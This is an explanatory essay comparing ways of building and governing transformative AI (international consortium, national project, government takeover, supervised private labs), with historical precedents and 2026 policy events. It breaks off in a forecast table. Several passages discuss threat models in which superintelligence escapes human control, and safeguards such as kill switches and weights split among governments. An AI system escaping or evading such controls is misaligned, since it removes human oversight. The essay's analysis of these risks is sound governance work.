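# How transformative AI might be built and governed: international project, national project, government takeover, or private labs under public oversight

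## The four arrangements and the decisions they assign

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to reshape the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. There is no agreement on which kind of institution should build it. Some people want a group of states to build it together. Others want one state to run its own project, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. A state might also take over a company that is already close to building it, or leave the work to private companies and supervise them. Whoever builds it first may temporarily hold a large economic and military advantage, and will be handling a technology that its makers do not yet know how to control reliably.

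Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains the most capable models of its day. Training takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning the chips and data centres on which models train and run, and it produces a long list of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so many labs keep them private and let customers send requests over the internet through an interface called an API. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which 45 were released this way. The next most common choice was to publish the weights for anyone to download and use.

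Private companies build nearly all of these models. By Stanford HAI's count, industry produced 87 of the 95 and universities produced one; American organisations accounted for 50 and Chinese ones for 30. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies train competitive models in China. These include Alibaba, DeepSeek and the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If the US government wanted to control the frontier, it would have to deal with three companies, while the Chinese government would have to deal with many more.

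In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) wrote that he knew of no publicly known frontier project run by a state or an international organisation. In mid-2026, the leading US and Chinese labs were still in private or quasi-private hands, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* So, of the four arrangements, only private labs under public oversight exist in some form, and the other three are proposals.

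### Who owns, who commands, who can stop

| Arrangement | Who owns the project | Who commands it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International project | Several states, through a treaty organisation | A board on which the member states vote | The board; in some designs, individual members with a switch of their own |
| National project | One state | Officials who answer to the head of government | That government, or a legislature that withholds the money |
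| Government takeover of a lab | The state, or the old shareholders with the state in command | Officials placed over an existing company | The government; possibly a court, if the owners sue |
| Private labs under public oversight | Shareholders | Each company's executives and board | The company, and the supervising state as far as its legal powers reach |

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines an international project as one that the governments of multiple countries sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee, so a project they only fund doesn't qualify. The usual models are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which countries held votes roughly in proportion to what they invested.

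The best-known sketch of a national project is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner expected the US government to end up "at the helm", the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to pay trillions for chips and power. This is centralisation in the strict sense that only one project in the country may train the most capable models.

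In a government takeover, the state takes control of an existing company, either by acquiring its shares or by directing it without changing who owns it. One possible legal route in the United States, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), is the Defense Production Act, under which the executive can compel companies to accept contracts that the national defence requires. A takeover may lead to a national project, since the state could seize several labs and merge them. But the two are distinct, because a state can also seize one lab and leave its competitors running. It would then have no monopoly, and the lab's staff would be people who had chosen to work for a different employer.

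Private labs under public oversight is the widest category of the four. At one end the state does little more than read safety reports. At the other the labs look like defence contractors. Bostrom describes how that works for firms such as Lockheed Martin: the US government typically owns none of the company, yet it is the main buyer, grants the security clearances, restricts what foreigners may learn, and places its own employees in the plants. (Bostrom's own proposal, to open ownership of the labs to investors worldwide, also belongs in this category.)

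These are pure types, and real cases mix them. For example, Forethought's international project would hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to do the development. Nationalisation can also be partial. The Cairo Review divides it into custody of the models, release authority (the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available), control over access, and final authority over everything else. A state can acquire these powers one at a time. In the article's most likely sequence for the United States, the government first gains visibility through reports and tests. Then it makes some deployments conditional on its permission, and later it draws the labs into classified work and directs part of their capacity. It takes ownership last, if at all. "Soft nationalisation" is the usual name for this gradual gain of control without ownership.

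### Seven decisions

Because the types blur, it helps to ask of any proposal who makes particular decisions. Every arrangement has to give at least these seven to somebody:

1. Starting a training run. Somebody commits the chips, the electricity and the money, and settles what the model should be good at.
2. Using the model internally. A lab can put a new model to work on its own research before any outsider has seen it. If AI comes to do most of the research that produces better AI, the resulting rapid run of progress (an intelligence explosion) could happen entirely at this stage, and rules that apply only at release would miss it.
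3. Guarding the weights. This covers where the copies sit, who may touch them, and who pays for protection against foreign intelligence services.
4. Releasing the model. A company can switch off an API. Nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded.
5. Allowing military use. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this in early 2026, when the company would not support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.
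6. Sharing the profits, whether among shareholders, taxpayers or countries. Forethought's plan reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models of their own.
7. Halting. Somebody must be able to stop a training run or shut down a working system, if necessary against the wishes of the people in charge of it. Outsiders may hold a brake as well: one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

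The answer on paper (formal authority) can differ from the answer in practice (actual control), as the following case already shows.

### An example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a lab finishes a model that is better than most human experts at finding unknown flaws in software. Defenders can use it to repair systems and attackers can use it to break into them, so it matters a great deal who gets it first. The maintainers of important software can fix much of what it finds if they have it a month before anyone else, but they get no head start if the weights go online on the first day.

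With private labs under oversight, the company makes the first choice, as Anthropic did in April 2026. It announced a model called Mythos with roughly these abilities, withheld it from the public, and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The government gained a formal role on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models the order covers, and that their developers may choose to give the government access 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

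Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its public version. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in effect the public lost access altogether. Later that month OpenAI confined its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On paper, the company decides whether to release a model and the government may examine it, but in June 2026 the government made that decision twice.

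In a national project, the head of government or an official with delegated power, rather than a company, chooses who receives the model. The intelligence agencies are likely to receive it first, which creates a conflict of interest. The NSA, for example, protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones, and The Cairo Review cites reports that the agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that learns of a flaw can get it repaired or keep it for later use. If the government holds the only copy of the model, no private lab can use it to find the same flaw and tell the software's owner.

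A takeover also gives the decision to officials, and a model like this one could plausibly prompt the takeover. The Cairo Review lists a model that crosses a recognised threshold in cyber or biological capability first among its possible triggers. By the time officials take control, the company may have given partners access and signed contracts with them. The officials would have to decide whether to cut those partners off halfway through their repairs, and they would need the company's engineers to stay and help.

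The international case depends heavily on the voting rules. Under Forethought's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Deployment and the release of weights are "major decisions", which need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine it proposes. The United States could therefore block a release of the flaw-finding model but would need at least five other founders to approve one. Internal use isn't among the major decisions the plan names, so the United States could presumably order the project to use the model on its own research without anyone else's consent. That seems a surprising gap, given how much could happen at that stage.

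### What counts as a good arrangement

Advocates of all four arrangements tend to appeal to the same goals but weigh them differently. Safety means that the builder has the time and the motive to test a system, and to pause if the tests go badly. Security means that no foreign state or criminal group can steal the model's weights. Preventing tyranny means that no person, company or government can use the system to gain power that no one can challenge. Legitimacy concerns whether the people affected have reason to accept the decision-makers' right to decide. Fairness between countries concerns how much money and influence people outside the host country get.

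Speed matters because a slow project may lose to a less careful one, and because officials who need a year to write a rule can't govern a technology that changes every month. Feasibility matters because a treaty offers no protection unless governments sign it. An arrangement is feasible if the governments and companies that hold power now would agree to it and could set it up in time. Forethought ranks political feasibility first among its requirements, above keeping superintelligence out of any single country's control.

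Bostrom argues that no structure can fully achieve all such goals, and some of them conflict. Adding member countries makes a project more legitimate but also gives spies more ways in. A monopoly gives its owner room to slow down, which is good for safety, but also gives that owner nearly unchecked power. Bostrom adds that the structure has to hold together during an intelligence explosion, when the temptation to break its rules will be greatest. Its success in calmer times is little evidence that it will.

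### Other ways to divide the field

*Who builds it?* is only one way to cut the subject. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, starts from whether anyone should be building it. Its four trajectories are an internationally coordinated halt, for which states first build the legal and technical means (the "Off Switch"); a US national project that races for superintelligence and for control over AI development worldwide; a "light-touch" world of lightly regulated companies; and a stand-off in which states keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The team rates each on four dangers:

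| Trajectory | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the team's own judgements, and they rely on its view that near-term superintelligence would by default escape human control. Someone who thinks control is easier would lower the two "High" ratings in the first column, and the case for a halt would be much weaker. The comparison between the national project and the light-touch world would change less, because it also rests on the team's expectation that a national project would reduce misuse but raise the risks of war and of a lasting bad regime.

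The trajectories only partly match the four arrangements. The US National Project is a national project, and Light-Touch is the loosest form of private labs under oversight. The team wrote in May 2025 that Light-Touch resembled the world at the time, but that is harder to maintain after June 2026. A halt is a decision not to build, which any of the four arrangements might one day have to carry out, and rivals could threaten sabotage no matter who owns the project. An international project appears only as a possible later step, once a halt has given enough time.

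Other reports classify scenarios by geopolitics or pace. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes four phases: the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one alone has it, and both have it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, places five scenarios on two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) also considers concentration. In "Cold War 2", one of its eight scenarios, decentralised development strengthens America's rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* comes closest to the division by ownership. It distinguishes whether the first project to reach AGI is government-led or private, whether it belongs to one government or several, and whether a coalition of democracies or all countries govern it. These distinctions matter to its argument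 because the project might become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion.

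## The case for an international project

A national project, a government takeover and a supervised private lab would all leave the first superintelligence inside one country. Advocates of an international project argue that if AI could do the work of that country's soldiers, police, scientists and officials, its government would no longer need those people's cooperation, and would need its allies even less. They therefore want several governments inside the project from the beginning, each with some power to refuse.

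William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy would. First, each member fears that the others will dominate it, so it demands checks before it signs. Second, few democratic leaders want to be autocrats, so the median leader of several democracies is much less likely to want autocracy than one leader picked at random. Suppose one leader in ten would like to be an autocrat. If nine leaders vote as equals and their characters are independent, the chance that at least five of them want autocracy is a little under one in a thousand. Independence is a generous assumption, because political moods cross borders. The assumption of equal votes is a bigger problem, because if one country has 52% of the vote, its leader is always the median voter, and the risk returns to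 one in ten on any question decided by a simple majority.

A joint project could also buy time. A developer that is nine months ahead of everyone else can stop for eight and still be first, while a developer that is two weeks ahead can hardly stop at all. By pooling money, chips and talent, and by closing down competing projects among its members, a coalition might get a longer lead than any one country could. MacAskill thinks that even the ability to pause for a few months at a time would be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. The pause is worth most once AI systems can do research themselves, since the project can then put a great many of them to work on safety. (Whether one project is safer than several overall is a separate dispute, which also turns on theft and sabotage.)

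The remaining argument concerns the countries outside. Imagine a government that is behind and has a probability *p* of getting to AGI first. Winning is worth *W* to it, losing is worth *L*, and racing costs *c*. If it can have *S* by staying out of the race, it will race only when

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *c* > *S*.

If a national project promises outsiders nothing, staying out of the race (*S*) is about as bad for them as racing and losing (*L*), so even a small chance of winning (*p*) can justify racing. An international project can raise *S* by offering outsiders income, access to the models and a promise not to attack them. It can also lower *p* by extending its lead, and lower *L* by refusing to trade with countries that race and lose. Its ability to raise *S* is doubtful, because it would have to keep most of its promises after it had become too strong for anyone to enforce them. Outsiders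 would have to trust the project's internal checks, so this argument depends on the one about dictatorship.

MacAskill tentatively concludes that an international project is the most desirable of the feasible options, after comparing it with national, private and United Nations projects. A UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but it would need more concessions to authoritarian governments, and the Security Council could paralyse it. He has become more hesitant since writing the first version, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibilities that the intelligence explosion will be muted and that companies will solve the control problem for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for any monopoly.

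### MacAskill's design

The design's working name is "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium. MacAskill expects many of its details to be wrong, but he wanted a proposal concrete enough to criticise, and he attached a draft treaty.

MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are the "Five Eyes", which already share secret intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply equipment and components that makers of advanced chips need. The smaller countries would form a coalition first and then bargain with the United States together. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, the home of TSMC, because he wants China to be able to join later, and a founder's seat for Taiwan would make that harder. Taiwan could still buy shares under the name Chinese Taipei. China, the European Union and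 companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy shares.

Members pay for the project in proportion to their equity, and votes follow equity too:

| Holder | Share of equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | The plan doesn't specify |
| Later members, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

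The American share of the votes could rise well above 52%, because shares held by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% carried no votes either, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78%, which is more than the two-thirds required for major decisions. The only remaining check would be the rule that two-thirds of the founders must also agree. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this rule, but his draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. The omission is probably an oversight, but another government that signed the draft as it stands might have no veto over any decision.

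The major decisions include deployment, the release of weights, the choice of the lab that does the work, limits on the AI's "constitution" (for example, that it must not be loyal to any one country or person), the right to commercialise the technology, the expulsion of countries from good standing, amendments to the treaty, and enforcement. Since the United States' 52% of the vote is enough to block a two-thirds majority, the other members could never vote to enforce the treaty against it.

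MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, where electricity is comparatively cheap, and the rest would be in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that unlocking them requires agreement from two-thirds of the founding countries.

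Shamir's secret sharing is one way to do this. The project picks a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the decryption key, and gives each of the nine founders one point on the curve. Any six points determine the polynomial and hence the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders acting together learn nothing about it. This protects stored copies well, but a model has to be decrypted to run, at least with ordinary hardware, and half of the machines that run it are on American soil. A government that sent soldiers into the buildings that house them might get working weights without needing anyone else's point. The remaining safeguard is the kill switches, which MacAskill concedes the United States might not accept. His fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

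The project hires companies to develop the models, but it owns the models and the intellectual property. It funds training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project pause and resume development, but anyone who thinks the world needs more years to prepare will see it as a serious drawback.

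Outside the project, member countries may not train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model isn't gaining the ability to automate AI research. Smaller models remain legal, though the project can move the threshold as methods improve. A companion note, summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), argues for restricting only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Companies would object less to a narrow ban, and rivals would have less to gain from racing. The note leaves open whether anyone can separate the abilities in this way. It may be hard, because a model that is very good at programming and mathematics already has many of the skills of an AI researcher.

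Countries that stay out receive benefits if they refrain from unauthorised frontier training and don't attack members. They get cheap but restricted access to the models, the right to trade in AI products, a commitment that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the reserved 10% of equity. Half of that 10% is split equally among countries and half is divided by population. If every country qualified, India, with roughly 18% of the world's people, would hold a little under 1% of the project, and Tuvalu about 0.03%. Even a small share could exceed a country's present income if the project did most of the world's work. Members also get profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy frontier chips. A country that breaks the rules loses all AI-related trade.

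Members must replace the whole treaty within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first, so that a handful of governments don't settle the long-term future in the first negotiation.

**Why the United States might join.** The United States has the most to give up because it leads in AI, and much of MacAskill's case concerns why it might join anyway. Partners would share the cost, which matters if the largest training run reaches $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as he projects from current trends. They could guarantee the project first access to cutting-edge chips and persuade the Dutch firm ASML, which makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, to expand production. Foreign researchers might be more willing to help, and so might American researchers who would refuse to work on a project run only by their own government.

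The partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on it, or start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. Some countries could even threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. MacAskill admits that much of this is far outside current politics, but he expects that to change once leaders believe that a rival's AGI could leave them powerless. He adds that the threats needn't be very credible, because the plan requires so little of Washington.

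This seems right about feasibility, but a plan that takes less from the United States also protects everyone else less. The plan is also most likely to happen if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, and MacAskill thought they were more likely to see AI as just another technology like electricity or the internet. In that case, the offer is mostly to share the costs.

### Intelsat

The United States has accepted a bargain of this kind before, with Intelsat. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with shareholders and a few presidentially appointed directors. In August 1964 eleven countries signed an interim agreement for a single worldwide commercial satellite system. They divided ownership according to expected use, and Comsat, acting for the United States, received 61%. New members would dilute everyone's share, but a limit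 on dilution meant the American share could not fall below 50.6%.

Votes were proportional to investment, and a proposal on an important matter needed the votes of the largest holder, Comsat, plus at least 12.5 percentage points more. Comsat could therefore veto such proposals but needed some allies to pass them. It also managed the system day to day, wrote the specifications and awarded the contracts, most of which went to American firms. European governments complained that the majority owner was supervising itself. They had accepted the terms because the agreement was temporary and because the United States had the satellites and the rockets.

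The consortium put its first satellite, Early Bird, into orbit in April 1965, and by July 1969 its network covered the globe, just in time to carry the Moon landing. The members then renegotiated their terms in a permanent agreement, concluded in 1971 and in force from 1973, that tied each member's share to its actual use of the network and capped any single member's vote at 40%. A director general and an international staff took over management, though Comsat stayed on under contract until 1979. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell to about a quarter by the mid-1980s.

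This history is encouraging for MacAskill's proposal, because a dominant country took a majority to get started and later gave it up by agreement. But Intelsat's circumstances made that easier than it may be with AGI. The United States lost some contracts and influence when it gave up control of Intelsat, and no satellite could make its owner militarily supreme. The American share also took twenty years to decline, whereas an intelligence explosion might be over before the members could renegotiate. Under MacAskill's proposal, the American share stays at 52% until the members agree to change it, rather than falling with use as it did in Intelsat.

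Intelsat also lost its monopoly. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. France and West Germany built an experimental satellite, Symphonie, and the United States agreed to launch it only if it didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. The United States used its control over launches as an effective bottleneck, and the Netherlands or Japan might have similar power over chips. By 1984 the United States no longer ran Intelsat, and it stopped protecting the organization when President Reagan declared that competing satellite systems were in the American national interest. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

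### CERN and the MAGIC proposal

People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually mean a large public laboratory that many countries pay for together. Twelve European states founded CERN, near Geneva, under a convention that came into force in 1954. Members contribute according to national income, but each has one vote on CERN's council. The council controls the budget, the accelerators and the research programme, but not most of the scientists. Universities and institutes around the world employ the thousands of physicists who design the experiments and analyse the data, while CERN's own staff mostly build and run the machines.

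CERN has no authority over particle physics elsewhere. The United States and Japan have had their own accelerators throughout CERN's existence, and its members keep the right to build theirs. The convention also excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results public, but a lab that publishes everything can't keep its weights from a hostile state. So CERN is a good model for pooling money and attracting researchers, but it offers very little guidance on running a monopoly on something dangerous. It also spends only a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, about a thousandth of the cost of MacAskill's projected training run.

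*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) also proposes a shared laboratory, but this one would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium's members would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, though companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The laboratory would be highly secure and put safety ahead of speed, and the signatories would share the benefits equitably.

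MacAskill's project is an American-led commercial venture meant to stay ahead of its rivals. MAGIC would have no legal rivals. That would remove the pressure to hurry, which MacAskill's version only reduces, and let the consortium wait for years if the safety research went badly. Getting there would be difficult, and the paper presents the consortium as a goal without addressing whether the moratorium is politically feasible or how it would be enforced. But nearly all of the proposal's benefits depend on the moratorium, because without it MAGIC would be one more competing lab, though with better intentions and slower procedures.

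### The Baruch Plan

Governments have seriously discussed a worldwide monopoly on a dangerous technology once. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that cheated. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock, but only in stages, after the controls were working.

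Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with the bombs banned and destroyed first and inspection discussed afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were doing. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan got no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

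It isn't clear how much the plan itself was to blame for the failure. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in 1945, Soviet spies had already delivered much of the American design, and perhaps no wording would have persuaded him to stop. Still, AI would raise the same problem of who goes first. The leading country would want inspections in place before it shared a model, while the country behind would be reluctant to stop training and admit inspectors in return for only a promise. MAGIC has to solve this problem directly, because its moratorium must include everyone. MacAskill mostly avoids it by founding the project among allies and paying the others to stay out, though this gives up the certainty that nobody else is racing.

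### Objections

A treaty may take too long. CERN took about four years to get from the first formal proposal to a convention in force, and Intelsat's permanent agreement took four years from the opening of the conference. AI companies now release several generations of models in that time. MacAskill suggests starting with few countries and an interim text, as Intelsat did, negotiating its interim agreement in months. Forethought also describes an emergency version, in which the United States pauses frontier AI for a month once AI crosses agreed thresholds and calls other nations together to draft treaties. A month is very little time to settle voting, money and inspection, so the plan is realistic only if somebody has already done most of the drafting. That is a fair argument for work such as MacAskill's, even if one doubts that governments will use it soon.

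Spies are a harder problem. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British mission. Britain was the United States' closest ally, so a founding group of trusted partners would not be guaranteed to keep spies out. But Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also passed on secrets from Los Alamos, were Americans whom a purely national project would have employed anyway. An international project looks more vulnerable to spies than a well-run national one, but less vulnerable than today's private labs, whose defences against foreign intelligence services are probably weaker than those of a project that several governments pay to protect.

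Many people expect an international project to deadlock like the Security Council. MacAskill's voting rules reduce this risk by leaving ordinary decisions to the United States, so only major decisions can deadlock. A deadlock over deploying a model keeps it in the lab, which is inconvenient but cautious, while a deadlock over enforcing the treaty lets the offender carry on. For enforcement, it would be better to let a minority of founders trigger an inspection or a halt, and to require a large majority to cancel it. The kill switches do this crudely for halts, but because any of nine governments can use one, a single government could threaten a halt to extract concessions.

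Some free riders would collect dividends without having paid for the research, which is harmless because the 10% is what the project pays them not to compete. Others would take the benefits while secretly training a large model. At present, a run above 10²⁷ operations is hard to hide because it needs so many chips and so much electricity, but every improvement in training methods lets a cheat do more below the threshold. Losing AI trade would also hurt some countries less than others. If China can supply its own chips, it may decide that a fraction of the 10% is a poor substitute for its own AGI.

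The most damaging complaint is that the project would be American with an international name. MacAskill largely accepts this, but argues that the realistic alternative is American control with no partners, and that vetoes over a few decisions, such as the AI's loyalties, are worth having. His argument is persuasive if the vetoes hold. But the treaty alone can't make the United States comply, the draft may not contain the founders' veto, and American troops could reach half of the machines. The partners would still have their kill switches and their hold over the supply of chipmaking equipment. Stopping equipment deliveries would put real pressure on the United States, but slowly, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. Allies would do best to insist on hardware safeguards before the project has a powerful model, while the United States still needs something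 from them.

### What states have done

As of early December 2026, no group of states was jointly building frontier AI. The closest attempt is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory committed to open science, which seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched on 2 December. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it starts with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have committed €800 million of seed money over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU-hours of computing each year. EFAI's legal body still needs approval.

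A hundred million GPU hours equals about 11,400 chips running day and night for a year. On Nvidia's 2022 H100, at 40% of its theoretical speed, that comes to about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. This is a seventh of the level at which MacAskill's ban begins, and all five years together would still fall short of it. Newer chips would raise the total a few times over. EFAI therefore builds AI, but not frontier AI in the sense of the largest models, and it doesn't govern AI built by others. Its founders want to pursue research beyond large language models that is too long-term for venture capital and too big for universities. If they find a much cheaper route to powerful AI, the small budget will matter less, and the commitment to openness will need to be reconsidered. EFAI's design resembles CERN's much more than Intelsat's.

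On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a China-led treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. China describes WAICO's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance of AI, so it is intended to govern AI rather than build it. To govern frontier AI in practice, WAICO would need some power over the companies that make it. China could give it that power over Chinese labs, but it will have none over American labs as long as Washington rejects global governance.

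The Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science is a government research agenda covering access to data, computing and research integrity, according to Daws (2026) in *17 countries set out AI priorities for government science research*. The 17 countries that had endorsed it by October 2026 might get better science out of AI, and perhaps some practice in sharing computers, but they did not set up a joint frontier lab or impose binding rules on other frontier labs.

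The United States and China have made more progress in talks than their rhetoric suggests, but not towards a joint project. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, immediately warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

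Trump was blunter on 29 September, saying he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also reports a September poll by Reuters and Ipsos in which 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI down, so his position may not last beyond his presidency. By 2 October he had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology firms, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

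The refusal was only partial. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China. Xi asked for coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must remain under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

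Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the most specific result, an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that American labs must still keep their lead. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it covers only one use of frontier AI, and not training, internal use or release. Nobody has explained how either side would check the other's compliance.

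MacAskill's founding coalition looks more plausible than these talks might suggest. In mid-November the United States and a group of partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American programme for securing AI supply chains. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (박, 2026) lists Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea among the signatories, and says Germany and the Netherlands were due to sign the following week. Including the United States, seven of MacAskill's nine founders had therefore signed or were due to sign. The other two, Canada and New Zealand, are not listed. The declaration commits the partners to protect sensitive AI technology better against theft or illegal acquisition by adversaries, and they plan to set up working groups to carry it out. It does not cover building frontier AI or governing its use.

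## The case for a single national project

Advocates of a national project want one state, in practice the United States, to put its best AI researchers, most of its chips and its security services into one programme, under officials who answer to the head of government. A government that builds transformative AI alone doesn't have to negotiate with other governments first. It already has a legislature that can raise money, intelligence services that can guard the site, and courts that can punish people who leak secrets. Most advocates don't object to private enterprise in general, but they think a company can't protect superintelligence from foreign spies and shouldn't command it.

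In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, starts from the premise that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon in the world. Democracies put such weapons under elected governments. Nobody checks the president's nuclear arsenal by letting companies have arsenals of their own, and Aschenbrenner thinks it would be just as strange to trust a chief executive with superintelligence. An executive might even be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff's cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American presidents for more than two centuries. The special governance structures of AI labs, he writes, collapsed at their first test. (He presumably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took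 him back within five days.)

But AI could eventually replace those officers too, as advocates of an international project warn, so the two-century record is weaker evidence than it looks.

His security argument is more straightforward. If Chinese intelligence makes stealing the weights its top priority, he thinks a private company probably can't stop it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, concluding that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab already. Good protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and guards for the data centres, much of which only a state can provide. This is a strong case for government protection but a weaker one for a single project, because the government could protect three labs, though at greater expense.

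Aschenbrenner's other reason for a single project is that somebody has to make hard decisions quickly with incomplete information. Suppose the safety tests on a new model look ambiguous, and the researchers want to delay the next training run by three months. At the same time, intelligence agencies suspect that China has stolen the current weights and is racing ahead. At present the company knows about the tests and the intelligence agencies know about China, and a regulator that needs years to write a standard can't help either of them. A national project would give both sets of facts to the same people, and with no domestic competitor they could use some of their lead to work on safety. He isn't confident that they would decide well, but he is confident that startups would do worse.

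### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a prediction, and he gave dates:

| Forecast in 2024 | Date given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | OpenAI's o3 did so on advanced science questions by 2025, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* |
| A frightening demonstration, such as autonomous hacking of critical systems | Before the project begins | Anthropic's Mythos came close to this in April 2026 |
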